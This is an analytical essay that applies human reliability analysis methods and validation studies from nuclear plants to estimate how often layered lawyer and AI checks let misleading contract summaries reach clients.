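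At the law firm, a program could catch the old version of the contract, which every reader of the file misses, by comparing the uploaded file's date with the date of the latest amendment in the firm's register. This check fails only if the register is wrong or the dates are unreadable, and neither has much to do with how well a model reads contracts.

### Testing for shared errors without an answer key

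Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. The firm gives each model two opposite claims, one at a time, such as "Schedule 4 limits the client's right to leave" and "Schedule 4 does not limit the client's right to leave". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers. The rest stayed hidden because at least one of the models was consistently wrong. The method therefore gives a minimum count of shared errors, and a result of zero doesn't show that the models are independent.

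### What model checkers miss and what they catch

The weakness on omissions that Litvak found in AI reviewers seems hard to fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tried five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and more votes, on models that check clinical notes. None made the models reliable at finding omissions in a single note. The paper cites a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. But in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. The firm shouldn't assume that the lawyer or a second model will notice the missing exception unless something directs them to the schedule.

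Models catch some errors that people miss. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with a human evaluator who had found four errors in how cancer studies presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these, a miscalculated percentage. Only the evaluator noticed the other three, which were two faulty diagrams and a mislabelled table, but GPT-5 found three errors the evaluator had missed. These numbers are small, but the evaluator and GPT-5 found seven errors together and four each alone.

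In the same study, models tended to point out the same limitations in a paper, while experts pointed out different ones. If that also holds for contracts, a firm that already has one good model checking would gain more from having a lawyer read the schedules herself than from adding a third model.

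## A full calculation for a contract review

An event tree for the whole contract review combines the separate probabilities into the overall probability that the client receives a misleading summary. This can happen in three ways: the lawyer frames the question wrongly, the model's draft contains a material error that every check misses, or the lawyer introduces an error into a correct draft and nobody notices.

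A "material" error is one that would mislead the client. Bell and Swain narrow their worked example of a reactor emergency in the same way, listing 27 possible errors by control room operators and then dropping 16 that would not cause the failure under study.

The calculation assumes that the second model reads the whole contract, not just the quotations. It also assumes that whenever a check finds an error, someone corrects it properly and in time.

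### The inputs

All the inputs are illustrative. The table shows what evidence would replace each one.

| Input | Value | Evidence that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer frames the question wrongly | 0.01 | Calls to a random sample of clients to ask whether the summary answered their question |
| Senior lawyer misses a badly framed question | 0.5 | Test files with a wrong question, mixed into her ordinary work |
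| AI draft has a material error | 0.10 | Careful readings of randomly chosen contracts, compared with the drafts |
| Lawyer misses an error (basic) | 0.2 | Her results on contracts she reads without a draft |
| Second model misses an error (basic) | 0.3 | Its results on the same contracts, also without a draft |
| Senior lawyer misses an error (basic) | 0.1 | Her results on summaries that she knows nobody else has checked |
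| Lawyer spoils a correct draft | 0.01 | Comparison of correct drafts before and after her changes |
| Dependence between checks | None, then moderate or high | Records of which checks missed each known error |

A firm would have to collect most of this evidence itself. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviews the rules on AI in New York's courts and finds that they assume evidence nobody has. Existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams also objects that a generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample, so statistics can't show whether it is right. That is true of any one summary, but the event tree estimates how many summaries in a long run of similar reviews will be misleading.

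The lawyer's basic miss probability has the best support. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the default-judgment study, 66 law students checked court filings for defects. By the paper's figures, students without AI missed 24 of 105 defects (23 percent), and students with an AI assistant missed 18 (17 percent). The 17 percent includes defects that the assistant had correctly flagged, so it can't serve as the conditional miss probability.

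For the second model, the firm needs to measure false alarms as well as misses, because a low miss probability is of little use if the model gets it by flagging almost everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. On one set of planted omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by now an old model, caught 92 percent, which is a miss probability of 0.08. But more than half of the contracts it flagged had nothing wrong with them, and only 48 percent of its answers were right.

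### From independent to dependent checks

Suppose first that the checks are independent. Out of 100,000 reviews, 10,000 drafts have a material error. The lawyer misses 2,000 of these errors, the second model misses 600 of those, and the senior lawyer misses 60 of those.

The checks are unlikely to be independent, because both lawyers see the work that came before theirs and the two models tend to share mistakes. Suppose dependence is moderate for the lawyer and high for the other two checks. THERP's equations then raise the probability of missing an error from 0.2 to 0.314 for the lawyer, from 0.3 to 0.65 for the second model and from 0.1 to 0.55 for the senior lawyer. Of the 10,000 errors, 3,143 get past the lawyer, 2,043 also get past the second model and 1,124 get past all three checks.

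| Way to fail | Independent checks | Dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong question, senior lawyer misses it | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050 |
| Wrong draft, all three checks miss it | 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0006 | 0.10 × 0.314 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.0112 |
| Spoiled draft, last two checks miss it | 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003 | 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.0032 |
| Total | 0.0059 | 0.0194 |

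The client receives a misleading summary in about 0.6 percent of reviews if the checks are independent and 1.9 percent if they are not. Dependence multiplies the AI term by about 19 but only triples the total, because the framing term stays the same. Only one check can catch a badly framed question, so that check has no other check to depend on.

The dependent spoiling term is probably too high. The second model may well repeat another model's mistake, but it is less likely to repeat one the lawyer introduced. With the second model's basic miss probability of 0.3, the spoiling term would be 0.0015 and the total about 1.8 percent.

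*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides some evidence for high dependence between models. Six models each chose the missing clause in each of 119 commercial contracts. They were right 87 percent of the time, but all six failed on the same five contracts. If their errors were independent, all six would fail on about one contract in 200,000. The 15 hardest contracts accounted for about 75 percent of the errors. These figures imply that a second model would fail on roughly 60 percent of the contracts the first got wrong, which gives an *a* of about 0.54, slightly above THERP's high level. The missing clauses in the five contracts reversed a conventional default, much as an unusual exception in a schedule does.

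Successive human checks can also fail together. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a case in which a lawyer filed a document that relied on non-existent court decisions. The trial court did not notice and relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later overturned.

In an example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a person finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI finds 60 percent. If their errors are independent, adding the AI cuts missed hazards from 20 to 8 percent. High dependence would also halve the benefit here, since missed hazards would fall only to 14 percent. The paper says that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors.

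### Which step matters most

If the calculation assumes that the checks are independent, badly framed questions cause about 85 percent of misleading summaries, so a firm that trusted this result would concentrate on talking to its clients. If it assumes that the checks are dependent, errors in the AI draft cause 58 percent and badly framed questions cause 26 percent.

The next table shows how many misleading summaries each improvement would prevent in 10,000 reviews. Without any improvements, there would be 59 misleading summaries with independent checks and 194 with dependent ones.

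| Improvement | Prevented, independent checks | Prevented, dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the share of badly framed questions | 25 | 25 |
| Halve the share of wrong drafts | 3 | 54 |
| Halve the lawyer's basic miss probability | 3 | 30 |
| Halve the senior lawyer's basic miss probability for draft errors | 4 | 7 |
| Lower the senior lawyer's dependence from high to moderate | Not applicable | 84 |

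The last row shows the largest improvement, and it doesn't require a better model or a more skilled lawyer. The senior lawyer might achieve it by reading the schedules before she sees the summary, though nobody has measured how much that would lower her dependence.

### Replacing the second model with a lookup

Suppose the firm replaces the second model with a program that searches the contract for each quotation. The program misses 5 percent of quotation errors, perhaps because of bad scans, and can't detect any other kind of error. If half of the AI errors are quotation errors, the program's miss probability is

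0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525.

This is lower than the second model's 0.65, so the AI term falls from 0.0112 to 0.0091.

The whole event tree gives a less favourable result. When the lawyer spoils a correct draft, she probably rewords a sentence instead of altering a quotation, so the lookup won't detect the change. The spoiling term then rises from 0.0032 to 0.0050, and the total falls only from 0.0194 to 0.0190, or about four fewer misleading summaries per 10,000 reviews. A call to the client that caught 90 percent of badly framed questions would prevent about 45.

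Bell and Swain also judge design changes by their effect on the total probability of failure. In their reactor example, replacing a chart recorder with a digital meter cuts the probability of one reading error from 0.015 to 0.0025. The probability that the operators fail falls only from 7.3 to 6.0 percent, because the other errors remain. Also making a graph easier to read lowers it to 4.2 percent. They leave it to managers to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

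The comparison also depends on the assumption that half of AI errors are quotation errors. The lookup beats the second model on the AI term only if quotation errors make up more than about 37 percent of the errors that reach it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions were 54 to 86 percent of all errors. If contract summaries are similar, all other errors, including quotation errors, make up 14 to 46 percent, and the lookup could easily be the worse choice.

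The lawyer's check makes this more likely, because quotation errors are probably the easiest for her to find. Suppose she misses 10 percent of them and 53 percent of the other errors, so her average miss rate stays at 31.4 percent. Quotation errors then make up only 16 percent of the errors that reach the lookup, and the AI term rises to 0.0147, well above the 0.0112 with the second model.

A better plan is probably to add the lookup and give the second model a different job. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one ordinary AI checker flagged 84 percent of notes with added or altered content but only 10 percent of notes with an omission. Models did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and checked whether the note contained each one. One version of this method found 25 percent of omissions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of complete notes, while another found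 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent.

In the contract review, the second model could list every exception in the contract and then check the summary for each one. If it found 37 percent of the omissions that reached it, and the lookup handled the quotations, the AI term would fall to about 0.0059, roughly half its original value. This again assumes an even split between quotation errors and omissions. The 37 percent figure comes from clinical notes with planted omissions, so the second model might do worse on exceptions that the first model and the lawyer had both overlooked.

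### Varying two inputs tenfold

The share of wrong drafts and the share of badly framed questions are both uncertain, so it makes sense to vary them and see whether the AI term stays the largest. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three AI systems answered questions about 60 cases in Indian contract law and gave confident wrong answers in 6.7, 15.0 and 31.7 percent of them. The systems were answering legal questions, not summarizing contracts, but the results suggest that 0.10 could be several times too high or too low.

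Much also depends on what counts as an error. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law. A version trained further on contracts scored 83 percent when it drafted contracts from a list of agreed terms, but found only 24 percent of the points on a checklist for reviewing contracts. If a firm counted every missed checklist point as a material error, nearly all of the model's reviews would fail.

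The table covers shares of wrong drafts from 0.03 to 0.30 and shares of badly framed questions from 0.003 to 0.03, assuming the checks are dependent. Each cell shows the total probability of failure and its largest source.

| Wrong drafts | Wrong questions: 0.003 | Wrong questions: 0.01 | Wrong questions: 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.8%, spoiling | 1.2%, framing | 2.2%, framing |
| 0.10 | 1.6%, AI draft | 1.9%, AI draft | 2.9%, framing |
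| 0.30 | 3.8%, AI draft | 4.1%, AI draft | 5.1%, AI draft |

The ranking of the steps changes across the nine cells. The AI draft is the largest source of failure in five, framing in three, and spoiling, by a tiny margin, in one. Framing causes more failures than the draft whenever there are more than about 22 badly framed questions for every 100 wrong drafts. A firm that roughly knows this ratio can therefore choose between improving drafts and improving questions without knowing either rate precisely.

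The spoiling probability could also change the ranking. In Worledge and colleagues' study, students with the AI assistant wrongly rejected roughly 6 percent of satisfied requirements. If the lawyer spoiled 6 percent of correct drafts, the spoiling term would be 0.019, larger than the AI term. She probably spoils fewer, since she is more experienced than the students. But late changes can damage good work. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a trial in which about 100 law students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with AI. Many of the memos became modestly worse.

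Changing one input at a time also assumes that the others stay the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose instructions stated how often drafts contained errors, and counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. If a better drafting model got only 3 percent of drafts wrong and the second model therefore stopped checking, the AI term would be 0.0052 instead of the 0.0034 in the table.

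### How far to trust the total

Bell and Swain recommend comparing a best case with a worst case when the assumptions are doubtful. With no dependence between the checks, the total is 0.6 percent. With complete dependence, every wrong or spoiled draft gets past all the later checks, and the total is about 11 percent. That is a 19-fold range, compared with sixfold across the table above. When the two cases differ this much, Bell and Swain advise getting better data. The most useful data for this firm would be a record of which known errors each check missed, since that would show how dependent the checks are.

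The best estimate of 1.9 percent is not absurd compared with figures from other legal work. Carolino (2026), in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*, reports an analysis by Spellbook, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Spellbook rated 2.5 percent of the drafting errors or contracts it examined as high-risk, which meant that the contract's meaning had changed badly for at least one party. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted and found four with defects that should have prevented any judgment. Court staff had only a few minutes for each case, while the law firm has three checks, but the court staff did not have to start from an AI draft.

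## How accurate the estimates have proved

An analyst who used THERP, HEART or SPAR-H to choose every input could still get the contract calculation badly wrong. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such estimates by comparing them with one another and with errors people actually made. The four best-known tests all took place before language models came into use, so none includes a step done by AI.

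Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) say in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that a valid method must give accurate results across all the situations it is meant for and across competent teams of analysts. Agreement among analysts isn't enough, because they can all be wrong. If five analysts each estimate that the lawyer misses 2 percent of errors and she actually misses 20 percent, all five estimates are too low by a factor of ten.

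### Agreement between teams

The Ispra study of the 1980s mainly tested whether different teams' estimates agreed. They largely agreed only in the third round. This was a modest success, because by then the organisers had made many of the decisions that an analyst normally makes alone.

Agreement in the third round also couldn't show that the estimates were right. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that earlier HRA benchmarks mostly compared methods with each other, whereas the later study at Halden in Norway compared them with data.

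### Estimates and known error rates

In a study published in 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues compared 30 analysts' estimates of error probabilities for 30 tasks with the true error rates, which the researchers already knew. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a method developed for a British nuclear reprocessing plant.

*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, which applies HEART to giving drugs, summarises the results. The estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the true values, as did 23 sets of individual estimates. Precision, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, ranged from 60 to 87 percent and averaged 72 percent. The highest precision for HEART was about 77 percent.

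The estimates are clearly better than guesses. Suppose the true error rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 10,000 and certainty. Someone who answered 0.01 for every task would be within a factor of ten of the true rate for half of them, but the answers would not correlate with the true rates.

However, accuracy to within a factor of ten is much less useful for a law firm than for a reactor. If the lawyer's true miss probability is 0.2, any estimate from 0.02 to 1 meets that standard. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong and there is no other check, those estimates predict from 2 to 100 misleading summaries in 1,000.

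### Crews in the Halden simulator

The NRC's report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the largest test, in which 14 crews from a working plant each went through four accident scenarios in a full-scope simulator at Halden. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 tasks. The assessors reviewed these predictions before seeing the crews' results, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did so without seeing the predictions.

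There were two kinds of accident, each with an ordinary and a harder version. In one, a tube inside a steam generator breaks, and the crew has to work out which generator is damaged and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the ordinary version. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally help crews find the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 didn't isolate the generator as required.

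In the other accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and the crew has to cool the reactor manually. The harder version included false water-level readings. Simulator problems left only ten crews to analyse, and seven failed to start the manual cooling before the generators ran dry. The control room also displayed trends that could have alerted them, but the crews were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply.

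After the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the analysts' remaining estimates still typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the broken tube and about ten for the lost water supply. Many estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. The table shows four estimates by a team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP.

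| Task | Crews that failed | Estimated HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reactor's pressure after a tube breaks, ordinary version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| The same task, harder version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Hardest task after a tube breaks | All | 0.025 |
| Start manual cooling after missing the first deadline, harder version | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

If the estimates in the top two rows were right, results at least this bad would occur about one time in twenty for each row, so they are only weak evidence that the estimates were optimistic. Bad luck can't explain the third row. The team assumed that the crews had already diagnosed the problem by the time they entered the emergency procedures, so it counted only mistakes in carrying out the steps, although the crews still had to interpret what the reactor was doing.

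The estimate in the last row looks too high. In the simulator, all seven crews that had missed the first deadline still started the cooling before the core was damaged, though this would happen about 7 percent of the time if the estimate were right. The NRC blames the high estimate on a cautious assumption about the time available for diagnosis. Most other teams were also too pessimistic about this task because they used THERP's dependence rules. The NRC suggests that analysts weigh the effect of an earlier failure against any new information people receive afterwards.

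The study couldn't test small probabilities. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's 90 percent interval for the true HEP runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so one team's estimate of 0.0002 and another's of 0.1 would both be consistent with the result. The evidence is much stronger for difficult tasks. When seven of ten crews failed, the upper end of the interval was only about twice the lower end.

### Good explanations and poor numbers

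Some analysts were better at predicting how crews would fail than how often. Those who looked for specific ways crews could fail, as ATHEANA requires, often described what later happened in the simulator, but their probabilities weren't reliably better. Other teams correctly identified conditions that would make a task difficult but hardly adjusted the HEP for them.

Boring and Hendrickson describe a similar problem with marking essays. Two teachers can have the same opinion of an essay but give it different marks, because they convert opinions into marks differently. Likewise, two analysts might agree that the lawyer could easily overlook Schedule 4, yet one puts the probability at 0.05 and the other at 0.4. Both could still give the firm good advice about the schedule, even though at least one of their numbers must be badly wrong.

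The crews in Halden also surprised the analysts by responding quite differently from one another, even though they worked at the same plant with the same procedures. Most HRA methods assume a typical crew, and analysts often expect detailed emergency procedures to make crews respond in much the same way. Lawyers probably differ even more when they check drafts, since few firms prescribe step by step how to read a contract.

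### Differences between methods and between analysts

In the Halden study, nearly every team used a different method, so it was hard to know whether a poor estimate came from the method or the people using it. In the NRC's follow-up study in the United States, more than one team therefore used each method. Nine teams made predictions for five tasks in three scenarios. Two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, and three used a pair of methods from the power industry. Unlike the Halden teams, they could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

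The teams still disagreed substantially, though less than in Halden, and most of them gave higher probabilities to the more difficult tasks. The ASEP teams' estimates agreed somewhat better than the SPAR-H teams' did, but with only two teams for each method, this could easily be due to chance.

Some of the agreement was also misleading. Teams using the same method sometimes reached similar HEPs for different reasons. One team expected a failure to diagnose the problem, while another expected a failure to carry out the response. If two analysts both estimate a 20 percent chance that the lawyer approves a wrong draft, but one expects her to overlook the schedule and the other expects her to misunderstand it, the firm doesn't know what to fix.

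The differences came from both the methods and the analysts. Teams chose different shaping factors for the same condition, estimated different times for the same task and formed different impressions from their interviews. Some also tried to compensate for a method's poor treatment of diagnosis, so their results depended on their own ideas of what was missing.

The small number of crews limits the study more seriously than the small number of teams. Only four crews took part, and one couldn't complete one of the scenarios. If all four succeed at a task, the 95 percent upper limit on its HEP is 0.53. The study therefore provides good evidence about how analysts work but very little about which of their small probabilities were right.

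### The main criticisms

Swain himself listed many of HRA's weaknesses in a 1990 review, including too little data, too little proof that the estimates were accurate and poor agreement between experts. The later tests partly address these concerns, since Kirwan's analysts did much better than chance. But accuracy on known industrial tasks doesn't show that the same estimates would be accurate for a lawyer reading an AI draft.

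Also in 1990, the analyst Ed Dougherty argued that existing methods handled diagnosis and decisions badly, and that the field needed a second generation of them. The Halden results support his criticism. The Mexican team's worst estimate came from leaving out diagnosis, and the team did better on the lost water supply, where it included diagnosis. The results give less support to his call for new methods, because newer methods produced richer explanations but not consistently better probabilities.

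Adhikari and colleagues, in *Human Reliability Analysis*, object more generally to treating people like components. Unlike a valve, a person may take less care when the rest of the system becomes safer. An analyst who thinks of this can represent some of it with dependence and shaping factors. A defender of HRA could also point out that if a better description of human behaviour replaced the numbers, a manager couldn't use it to work out whether an extra check is worth paying for.

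They also warn that managers and regulators trust the models too much. An HEP of 0.0194 looks like a measurement even if every input was a guess. Analysts can help by rounding their results and giving a range, but the range has to be wide. Suppose estimates are normally distributed around the true value on a logarithmic scale. If 72 percent are within a factor of ten, as in Kirwan's test, 90 percent are within a factor of about 33. A task with an estimated HEP of 0.01 could plausibly have a true HEP anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.3.

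The hardest criticism to answer is that the result depends on who does the analysis. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance. The choice of method adds to the problem, because an analyst who wants a low estimate can probably find a respectable method that gives one. A review for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found 72 potential tools and immediately excluded 37.

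Getting separate estimates from several people should help. If four analysts' errors were independent, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale would halve the scatter, and about 97 percent of the averages would be within a factor of ten. In Halden, however, many teams underestimated the same hardest tasks, and averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the analysts share.

### Are the estimates good enough for ranking?

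Defenders of HRA usually argue that the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values. Adhikari and colleagues distinguish between using HRA to estimate a total probability of failure, perhaps for a licence, and using it to improve a design. They think HRA is probably most useful in design, where a rough ranking of possible errors can be enough.

The studies partly support this defence. Kirwan's correlations show that analysts could often tell error-prone tasks from safe ones. In Halden, the combined estimates ranked the four hardest tasks after a broken tube correctly, but many individual teams ranked the tasks wrongly. Some gave nearly the same HEP to tasks of very different difficulty.

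A ranking of steps works better when their true failure probabilities are further apart. The table shows the chance of correctly deciding which of two steps is more likely to fail. The calculation uses the scatter implied by Kirwan's 72 percent and assumes that errors in different estimates are independent.

| True difference between the steps | One analyst | Average of four analysts |
|---|---|---|
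| Factor of 2 | 59% | 68% |
| Factor of 10 | 78% | 94% |
| Factor of 100 | 94% | Over 99% |

HRA can therefore identify a step that is 100 times as dangerous as another, but it is barely better than chance when the difference is a factor of two. In the contract calculation with dependent checks, errors in the AI draft caused 2.2 times as many misleading summaries as badly framed questions did. With estimates this rough, an analyst would have only about a 61 percent chance of ranking those two sources correctly. The firm should measure both before spending much money on either.

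Comparing two designs for the same step can be easier because some errors cancel. If an analyst's estimates for the lawyer's check are three times too high both with and without a list of schedules, the ratio between the two estimates is still right. But this works only if the analyst has correctly judged how much the list helps. The Halden teams generally recognized that the harder version of the lost water supply would cause more failures. None of the four studies tested whether the changes analysts recommended reduced errors as much as the analysts had predicted.

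After calculating the HEPs, an analyst can also rank the tasks by HEP and check whether the order and the gaps between them make sense. Many of the Halden teams seem to have skipped this quick precaution. Lawyers at a firm could do it in half an hour, and they would notice at once if the list put a missing exception below a misspelled party name.

### Replacing judgement with data

In response to the Halden study, the NRC worked to improve SPAR-H and, with the Electric Power Research Institute, started the IDHEAS family of methods, which combines features of several older methods. IDHEAS-ECA belongs to this family, but it came after the four tests, so none of them covers it.

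Researchers have also tried to collect more data. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform in simulator training, and HuREX is a Korean framework for extracting human error data from simulators. SHEEP, from Idaho National Laboratory, supplements these with data from simpler simulators. Yang and Park report that it contains results from 36 professional operators and 36 students. Idaho's researchers use the differences between the two groups, and between the simulators, to infer what would happen in a full control room.

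The results on dependence come only from students, which is an obvious weakness of the cheaper data. Yang and Park found that dependence was weaker when two actions used different areas of the screen, but not significantly different when the actions were on different pages of the paper procedure. The six factors they tested explained only about 37 percent of the variation in dependence. These results are preliminary, and analysts still use THERP's original equations.

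Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, used SACADA more ambitiously, to build separate models of how operators fail at gathering information, making decisions and acting. The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and are meant to become part of the Phoenix method. Levine checked the decision model's probabilities against experience at German nuclear plants and compared the models with the results of the US study.

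Even these models depend on older numbers. For task load, Levine derived the probabilities for the two heavier levels from SACADA but used a multiplier from SPAR-H for the normal level. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers come from THERP, so a small part of a model built on new data may rest on judgements from the 1980s. This is probably unavoidable for now, but analysts should be able to see where each number came from.

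In a talk titled *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) asks whether data could replace HRA methods altogether. This seems unlikely for rare emergencies, since even a large collection will contain few examples of any particular combination of failures. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may be more alert than crews on an ordinary night shift. Bye lists more modest uses for data, such as testing the methods, giving analysts detailed examples of what makes a scenario hard and comparing digital with analogue control rooms.

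### Problems that AI makes worse

The Halden results suggest that estimates of how often people miss AI errors may be too low. Analysts were too optimistic about several tasks in which crews had missing or false readings, and a lawyer checking a fluent draft that omits an exception is in a similar position. In the dermatology study, doctors missed more than twice as many of the AI's errors as they would have if their own errors had been independent of the AI's. If an HRA table gives a low probability that the lawyer will miss the error in a convincing draft, the firm should suspect that the real figure is higher.

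An analyst of AI-assisted work has even less data than Swain had, and new versions of the tools make tables of error rates harder to keep up to date. Suppose a firm changes model every eleven weeks and reviews 100 contracts a week. Each version produces 1,100 drafts, of which perhaps 110 are wrong. If the lawyers miss 33 of those, the estimated miss probability is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 21 to 39 percent. A firm that reviews only ten contracts a week gets about 11 wrong drafts from each version. If its lawyers miss three, the interval runs from 6 to 61 percent.

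Large validation studies would be hard to keep current as AI models change. The NRC published its international report twenty months after the manuscript was finished. That delay hardly mattered for control rooms that stay much the same for decades, but a similarly delayed report on AI-assisted work would probably describe models that most firms had already replaced.

### Problems that may be milder

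Errors in professional work are often common enough to measure. A law firm might find several wrong drafts in a week, whereas nuclear analysts need human error probabilities for events that may never happen at a particular plant. The Halden study's results were clearest where crews often failed, and many checks of AI output probably fail often too.

The records are also easier to collect. The researchers in Halden had to combine simulator logs with audio and video recordings and interviews. A law firm's software can save every draft, correction and approval, along with how long the lawyer had each schedule open. These records can show whether she opened Schedule 4, but not whether she understood it.

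Where the work can be repeated cheaply, a firm could run its own small version of the Halden study. For example, it could plant five kinds of error in 200 drafts, 40 for each kind. Before the lawyers start, two or three analysts would separately estimate how many errors of each kind the lawyers will miss. If the lawyers miss 8 of the 40 omitted exceptions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 36 percent, which is narrow enough to show that an estimate of 2 percent was too low. If the analysts can't even rank the five kinds of error by how often the lawyers miss them, the firm should stop relying on their estimates and measure the rates instead.

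A firm can also check its overall prediction much sooner than a reactor's operators can. If it predicts a failure rate of 1.9 percent, a careful audit of 200 signed summaries should find about four that are misleading. If the prediction is right, the chance of finding 12 or more is less than one in 1,000. After a result like that, the firm could use the saved drafts to tell whether the model made more errors than expected or the checks caught fewer. But the firm has to pay for these audits, since it can't count on clients to complain.
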